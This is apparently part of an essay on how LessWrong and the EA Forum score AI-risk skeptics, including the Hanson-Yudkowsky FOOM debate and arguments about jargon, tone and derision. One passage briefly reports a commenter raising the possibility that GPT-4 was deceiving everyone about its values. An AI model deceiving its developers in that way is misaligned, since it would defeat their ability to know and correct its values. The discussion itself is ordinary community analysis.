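All three are below 1.50, and the one text by an outsider is furthest below. This is consistent with LessWrong being harder on skeptics than the EA Forum is, and hardest on outside skeptics. But there are only three posts, and their scores come from different dates and are compared with a rough average for posts from a later year. The outsider's text is also a podcast interview, which may do worse than an essay anyway.

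A deeper problem with using one forum to measure quality on the other is that this can't detect a bias they share. Suppose a post deserves 100 points on the EA Forum and 150 on LessWrong, but voters on both take off a fifth because it is skeptical. It gets 80 and 120, and the ratio is still 1.5. The two forums have many users in common, so they could plausibly share such a bias.

Other measures of quality have their own faults. Votes in the annual review come from the same community. Expert raters would probably disagree about AI risk themselves, and would tend to find the arguments for their own side better. An EA Forum user who had been arguing that advanced AI is not near gave this tendency as the reason they almost never downvote for bad reasoning. They argued that downvoting bad reasoning on a controversial subject will statistically amount to downvoting disagreement.

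*VASTU* (2026) found that language models, which might seem more neutral, have difficulty recognizing what online communities value. One of its prompts asked a model to work out a Reddit community's values and then judge whether a comment would be in the top 5 percent by upvotes. Even a model that did this perfectly would not help here, because it would reproduce any bias the voters had.

*AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* sorts commentary on AI by worldview. One of its categories is "Paradigm Skeptics", who doubt that current methods will lead to general AI and want more attention on present harms. Labeling LessWrong posts in a similar way would be a start toward finding out whether optimists are downvoted, though the "Paradigm Skeptics" category combines doubts about timelines with a view about priorities.

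An experiment could avoid the need to measure quality. The EA Forum user imagined a popular member opening a pseudonymous account and arguing, with their usual care, that advanced AI is not near, and expected the account to earn much less karma per post. The writer's skill would stay the same, but the account would lack the member's reputation as well as their popular opinions. To separate the two effects, the member would need a second new account that argued the usual view. This would also deceive readers. Volunteers could instead vote on the same essay under different authors' names, or on two essays by one writer with opposite conclusions.

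Two LessWrong posts from April 2022 come close to a natural experiment on whether optimists are downvoted. One asked readers to convince its author that humanity was as doomed as Yudkowsky believed, and it had 92 points in the list of links beneath the bet. The other, *Convince me that humanity isn't doomed by AGI*, asked for the opposite case, arguing that nobody could justify a 99 percent chance of destruction. Its score is not available.

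### Criticism that never got a score

All these methods start from posts, so they would miss criticism that nobody brought to LessWrong, possibly including Thorstad's. A ranking of published posts would also omit posts that moderators rejected and the arguments of readers who saw the scores and decided to keep quiet.

This could distort the results in either direction. If low scores drive away all but the most capable skeptics, the skeptical posts that remain will be unusually good. Their scores may then look healthy, and could even rise as the deterrent gets stronger. But a member may also link to an outsider's weakest essay because it is easy to refute, which would make outside skeptics look worse than they are. A researcher could look for the first effect by checking whether skeptical newcomers with a low first score are less likely to post again than other newcomers with the same score.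 Checking for the second would require a list of outside criticism compiled without looking at LessWrong.

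## Explanations for the difference in treatment

Comparing scores could show that outside skeptics score lower than inside ones, but not why. At least seven explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Quality of argument | Good arguments do well wherever they come from, and raters who can't see the author's name agree with the votes |
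| Knowledge of earlier debate | Outsiders who have read the main replies do as well as insiders |
| Vocabulary | Rewriting an outsider's argument in the forum's terms raises its score |
| Tone | Polite outsiders do well, and scornful insiders do badly |
| Standing | The same text does better under a well-known member's name |
| Strength of the rejection | Insiders who deny the danger do as badly as outsiders who deny it |
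| Presence | Outsiders who post their own work and answer replies do better than outsiders whose work somebody else posts |

The difference in treatment is mostly fair if it reflects the quality of the criticism, but outsiders have reason to complain if it reflects the critics' standing. It could also reflect how well critics know the earlier debate. Whether that is fair depends on the quality of the replies they ignore, since ignoring a good reply wastes readers' time but little is lost by ignoring a bad one.

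The explanations also overlap, because members probably judge quality partly by vocabulary. A critic who uses the right terms seems to have done the reading. A study that used members' ratings to control for quality could therefore hide an effect of vocabulary. Standing and vocabulary would probably matter most for middling posts, where a reader has to guess whether a confusing paragraph contains a good point. This would fit the early complaint that only middling dissent suffers.

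### A private language

Pope began his objections to Yudkowsky with an explanation he credited to Robin Hanson. Small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop an internal language, and skeptical outsiders usually don't bother to learn it. They then argue that the belief is implausible in general instead of addressing the insiders' specific arguments.

Both sides can behave reasonably and still end up annoyed. Outsiders can't learn the jargon of every small group with strange beliefs, and most of those beliefs are presumably false. Insiders, meanwhile, keep hearing the same broad objection from people who haven't read the answer to it. This would happen whether the group was right or wrong, so neither the outsiders' lack of engagement nor the insiders' jargon is evidence of whether the group is right.

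But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. Russell used a story about a robot fetching coffee to argue for instrumental convergence to LeCun without jargon, and they still disagreed about whether anyone would build such a robot.

Hanson has also written, in a passage quoted in *Is my view contrarian?*, that contrarian views are less accurate on average and that honest contrarians should admit that neutral outsiders have reason to doubt them. He says contrarians who want more credence than that should point to "strong outside indicators" that people like them tend to be right. By this standard, who has to supply the indicators depends on where the argument takes place. Hanson is the contrarian when he doubts AI risk on LessWrong, but for most of the site's history its members have been the contrarians everywhere else.

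### Hanson as a test case

Hanson has an academic post, like LeCun and Mitchell, but he has argued with this readership since before LessWrong existed. According to LessWrong's page on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again in person at Jane Street Capital in June 2011. MIRI then published both sides of the exchange as a book, which few organisations do for their critics. The book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), introduces Hanson as an associate professor of economics at George Mason University.

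The debate was about "FOOM", Yudkowsky's word for an intelligence explosion in a single AI system within weeks or hours. Hanson expected AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, with no single system getting far ahead of the others.

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a member called 1a3orn scored those predictions from the debate that fifteen years of evidence could test. Yudkowsky did better in dismissing Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising, and in expecting AI to arrive before computer emulations of human brains. Hanson did better on whether AI projects could share what they learned and on whether AI would need vast computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson "probably does a little better",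 but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

Many of the replies to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disputed the scoring. On sharing, 1a3orn had noted that people can merge two image generators by averaging their internal numbers. One commenter answered that two language models seem unable to exchange knowledge that way. Another cited papers that did it with language models, and the first objected that the models needed a common starting point and similar early training, which most large models don't have. On computing power, someone thought that a copy of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models, would have helped researchers in 2008 more than a shipment of modern chips.

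A later reviewer was struck that people still disagreed about how the predictions had turned out, and suggested that the predictions may therefore have been "astrology the whole time". This is a little harsh, because the predictions about Cyc and brain emulation were fairly clear. But the disagreement does make a track record a poor "outside indicator" for either man. It was also good-tempered, as members who thought 1a3orn had misread the evidence still praised the exercise, and nobody treated a verdict in Hanson's favour as absurd.

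### Hanson's doubts in 2023

Hanson restated his doubts in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), where he compared fear of AI to the human habit of "othering" groups that seem dangerously different. On LessWrong, one reader thought the main disagreement was over Hanson's claim that AI companies and their customers roughly choose an AI system's values, and sided with Yudkowsky that current methods can't do anything close to this. Another replied that developers had evidently done it with GPT-4, unless the model was deceiving everyone, which seemed unlikely.

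LessWrong members were willing to share Robin Hanson's work. Two of them separately posted links to another of his essays, and the one who posted *Robin Hanson asks "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?"* explained that a search for Hanson's name hadn't turned up the earlier link. LessWrong scores for these posts were not found. On the EA Forum, Arjun Panickssery's 2023 linkpost to the Quillette essay had 41 points on 26 August 2026.

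In a more detailed blog post from around the same time, Hanson accepted that a single AI system might suddenly destroy everything else, but thought this was too far from past experience to deserve much credence. He argued that history's three great accelerations, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, had each lifted large parts of the existing world together. Extrapolating from them, he expected the next transition to take roughly a decade, long enough for ordinary software testing to reveal problems with alignment.

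One reader objected that three transitions are too few to predict how long a fourth will take, since they give only two ratios between one transition and the next, and the error bars should be enormous. Another reader used the same history against him, arguing that each transition did start in a small part of the world and overwhelm most of the rest, though over much longer than a few weeks. Humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in East Africa, and the other human species are gone. Industry began with a few million people in Britain.

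A member who had "huge respect" for Hanson wrote a full rebuttal, asking whether anyone would use the history of economic growth to predict if one enormous nuclear bomb could wipe out humanity. People would reason from what a bomb does, and they would already need to know that to see that the growth trend was irrelevant.

Hanson replied in the comments that his critic objected to his way of estimating rates but had offered no other. He also pointed out that an AI system becomes far more intelligent than its rivals only after it has grown, so that intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice the growth. This is a good point. The best reply was that owners can miss things even when no superintelligence is hiding them. Developers don't fully know what a model can do even after training it, and serious faults in ordinary software go unnoticed for years. One commenter cited Heartbleed,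 a flaw in the encryption software that much of the internet relied on, which went undetected for about two years, and Log4Shell, which went undetected for about seven.

The rebuttal said that Hanson's summary of the pessimists' view passed the ideological Turing test, but complained that much of his post talked past them. A commenter told Hanson that he had written for the average academic and hadn't addressed Yudkowsky's main reasons, but thought this might be sensible given how earlier attempts to address them had gone.

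A critic can know the community's language well and still choose to argue like an outsider, as Hanson did. Only one member seemed to think he was ignorant, calling a remark of his "just ignorant (or incredibly dismissive)", and another reader then accused that member of overconfidence. Members were frustrated that Hanson relied on broad historical patterns when they wanted an argument about how an AI system would work. LeCun's critics made a similar complaint, but Hanson was there to answer his critics.

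It is hard to say how far Hanson rejects the basic case. A commenter on 1a3orn's review put his probability of doom below 1 percent. Another called this a common misconception and recalled Hanson putting the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30 percent. A third pointed out that people use "doom" differently, and that some non-pessimists are happy for AI to replace humans and settle the stars. Someone with that view could accept that AI systems will prevail and deny only that this would be bad.

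### The thread asking whether LessWrong is wrong

In 2023 a LessWrong member posted *How seriously should we take the hypothesis that LW is just wrong*, a question about AI's effect on the 21st century. The member asked how likely it was that AI wouldn't matter much by 2100, how likely it was that AI would matter but standard techniques would be enough to align it, and how well the site's users reasoned. They especially welcomed answers from critics.

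The question came from a comment by 1a3orn on why many machine learning engineers don't bother to answer arguments for a high chance of doom. Seen from a distance, 1a3orn wrote, the field of alignment has three discouraging features:

- Its members have long disagreed about basic matters.
- It has many theories, but few of them have led to concrete predictions that differ from what everyone else expects.
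- It will carry on however well somebody criticizes any one part of it.

1a3orn thought an engineer could reasonably take these as evidence that the field's reasoning was flawed, but allowed that the evidence might be misleading.

The lack of distinctive predictions is the most serious of the three. Long disagreement about basics is normal in philosophy and in young sciences, and a field may survive criticism of its parts because its conclusions don't depend on any one of them. Each step of the basic case has several supporting arguments, so a critic who refutes one still has to answer the rest. This happened to Belrose and Pope a year later, when their opponents replied that they had refuted the wrong version of the counting argument. People in the field see this as having more than one reason for a belief, but an engineer with little time to spare probably sees an argument that changes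 whenever someone criticizes it, and can reasonably decide not to engage.

1a3orn's account also explains why skeptics' presence on the forums and their knowledge of the subject go together. If most qualified skeptics decide the argument isn't worth joining, members will mainly meet skeptics who have already spent years on the subject and skeptics who comment on it in passing.

Jim Babcock, who posts as jimrandomh, replied that the idea of AI not mattering much by 2100 "belongs in the settled-questions bin next to theism". He argued that people working at the frontier of a subject need spaces where they can take the basics for granted, even if the general public doesn't accept them. He also thought LessWrong's users probably reasoned better than most people, because so many of them had worked hard at it.

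That is the kind of outside indicator Hanson asked for, but it is weak because it measures effort, and many groups have put great effort into reasoning and still been wrong.

A reader gave Babcock's reply a strong downvote for its tone. The reader agreed that the question was settled, but only because AI's impact was already so enormous that the question was easy to answer. This is one case of a voter penalising a member for sounding dismissive, even though the member was defending the site's usual view. The reply's total score was not found.

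Babcock treated only AI's importance as settled, though readers could easily mistake his answer for a refusal to discuss AI risk. He called the difficulty of alignment the core question and treated it as open. He said that difficulty comes in degrees and that most people's views fall between "trivial" and "impossible". He leaned toward "hard" but said his estimate could change substantially.

### When to take the basics for granted

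Taking basics for granted obviously saves effort. A forum that reopened every premise for every newcomer would never get to anything else. A rough way to decide is to reopen a premise when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the premise is wrong, q is the chance that this particular critic would expose the error if there is one, L is the cost of leaving it in place, and c is the cost of the discussion. Suppose that a thread takes up 100 hours of readers' time, that the error would waste 50,000 hours of research, and that the premise has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If a critic repeats a familiar objection and has a 5 percent chance of exposing the error, the discussion saves 25 hours on average and isn't worth having. If a critic has a new objection and a 50 percent chance, it saves 250 hours and is.

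The policy goes wrong mainly when people misjudge p or q. The people who estimate p already accept the premise, so if they are overconfident, following the rule will keep them from checking. Moderators have to guess q from signs such as whether a newcomer mentions the standard replies, which a critic with a new objection may not know.

The other danger is that when one claim is settled, people may treat related claims as settled too. The claim that AI will matter a great deal was a safe assumption in 2023 and is safer now. The claim that AI will probably take control from humans is a different one, and someone who rejects it shouldn't be treated like someone who doubts that AI will matter.

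Fast takeoff may be a premise that went too long without enough scrutiny. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an EA Forum post, argues that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident in it. Its supporters hadn't yet addressed many of the possible counterarguments, and when people later published the case for a slower takeoff, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to it. That doesn't prove that a policy of taking basics for granted caused the delay. Hanson was disputing fast takeoff in front of its believers by 2008, so having a critic present was evidently not enough to resolve the issue quickly.

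### Whether derision is a useful signal

Members argued about contempt for opponents most directly in August 2025. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared "moderates", who ask AI companies for cheap safety measures, with "radicals", who campaign for costly restrictions. He thought moderates had a big advantage in forming accurate beliefs because they talk to well-informed people who notice bad arguments.

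Yudkowsky asked how the moderates at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had come to believe things that now looked "fucking nuts". His first example was the "bio anchors" report, which used comparisons with the brain to estimate when AI might match humans and gave a median of about 2050. His second was Carlsmith's estimate of a 5 percent risk, which Yudkowsky said assumed only an 80 percent chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. Yudkowsky thought people became moderates by choosing beliefs that sounded reasonable to their friends.

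Readers quickly corrected Yudkowsky, pointing out that bio anchors came out in 2020, not 2021, and that Carlsmith's 80 percent referred to strong incentives to build a narrowly defined kind of system, not to anyone trying to build one. Yudkowsky accepted the corrections and said he had been posting from his phone. Another reader noted that bio anchors had given human-level AI about a 25 percent chance by 2040. Even if Yudkowsky's median at the time was 2040, as one member inferred from his writing, the forecasts differed by 25 percentage points for that year, which is a small gap in this field.

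One member defended the scorn, arguing that derision warns people not to cooperate with something and that politeness weakens the warning. An opponent answered that a sneer can mean either "this work will mislead you" or "I'll think less of you if you take it seriously", and that only the first helps a listener find the truth. The opponent added that someone who believes certain people aren't worth engaging with should say so and give reasons, so that others can disagree. A third member objected that Yudkowsky had given reasons, in a long essay on the bio anchors report. The opponent replied that the essay criticized the report's arguments, which was the right thing to criticize, but didn't show that anyone should refuse to cooperate with the report's supporters. The defender eventually conceded that their own account had a problem.

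Derision does carry information if the speaker is selective. Suppose half of all reports are bad, and someone derides 80 percent of the bad ones. If this person also derides 60 percent of the good ones they disagree with, then among reports they disagree with, a derided one has a

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57 percent

chance of being bad, hardly more than before. If they deride only 8 percent of the good ones, the chance rises to 91 percent. Listeners would have to know how often the speaker is scornful of good work, and most don't. Getting two checkable facts wrong in the same comment doesn't help.

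The better defence was that Yudkowsky wanted readers to learn from a mistake in reasoning, just as mathematicians look for the faulty step in a published proof after someone finds a counterexample. The faulty step was visible all along. A critic in the thread replied that people should show that something is obvious before events reveal the answer, because afterwards those who had been unsure will easily persuade themselves that they knew. The critic also thought Yudkowsky's scorn didn't convince his opponents, who disputed his premises, or those who already agreed with him. In the critic's view, it made some sympathetic readers more confident without giving them a new argument, and it alienated onlookers.

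Some commenters on Shlegeris's post complained that its use of "radical" made one side sound mistaken from the start.

Yudkowsky scorned insiders who worked on AI risk because they thought it extremely important, so contempt on LessWrong is not limited to outsiders or people who deny the danger. Readers objected to scorn from the site's founder as they had to scorn from Bentham's Bulldog, which slightly supports the tone explanation. But no scores were found for the comments, so it isn't clear whether Yudkowsky's standing protected him from downvotes.

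### The explanations and the cases

The critics differ in several ways at once, which makes the explanations hard to separate.

| Critic | Knew the earlier debate | Tone | Standing on the forum | View of the danger | Posted the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Yes | Civil | High | Serious | Yes |
| Grace | Largely | Civil | High | A reasonable concern | Yes |
| Pope | Yes | Civil | Moderate | About 5 percent | Yes |
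| Hanson | Yes | Civil | High | Unclear | No, but replied |
| Karnofsky | Yes | Blunt but civil | Low | Serious | Yes |
| Barak and Edelman | Partly | Civil | Low | Doubted a takeover | Yes |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Partly | Scornful | Low | Genuine | Yes |
| LeCun | Little sign of it | Combative | Low | Dismissed it | No |
| Mitchell | Little sign of it | Civil | Low | Dismissed it | No |

Karnofsky and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog make the most useful comparison. Both were outsiders who thought the danger was real, and both posted their own attacks on the forum's leading figures. Readers welcomed Karnofsky's post but voted the blogger's below zero, so none of those shared features can explain the difference. Tone might explain it, but so might quality, because readers complained about the blogger's weak arguments as well as his insults. The readership had also changed in the eleven years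 between the posts.

Insiders' scores are some evidence against a large penalty for rejecting the basic case. Pope was much more optimistic than Grace, yet his reply to Yudkowsky and her post had nearly the same score in February 2026. Christiano's reply scored far higher than either, possibly because his claim was milder, because he had greater standing, or because he answered "AGI Ruin" while it was still new.

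Pope's own posts show how much the seven explanations leave out. In the same February 2026 scores, his earlier essay on the evolution analogy had less than a quarter as many points as his reply to the podcast, although his knowledge and general outlook were much the same when he wrote each. The most likely reason is that many more people wanted to read about the podcast.

LeCun and Mitchell had little standing on LessWrong, didn't use its vocabulary and showed little sign of having followed its debates. Both also dismissed the danger and were absent from most of the discussion. Any of these could have made members impatient with them, and it's unclear from these two cases which did. Hanson's reception rules out a simple dislike of academics, but his knowledge, standing and willingness to reply all favoured him, so there is no way to tell from his case which of them mattered.

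A more informative case would be an outsider who knew the literature, wrote politely, posted the essay themselves and denied the danger outright. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini come closest, but they were optimistic about language agents in particular.
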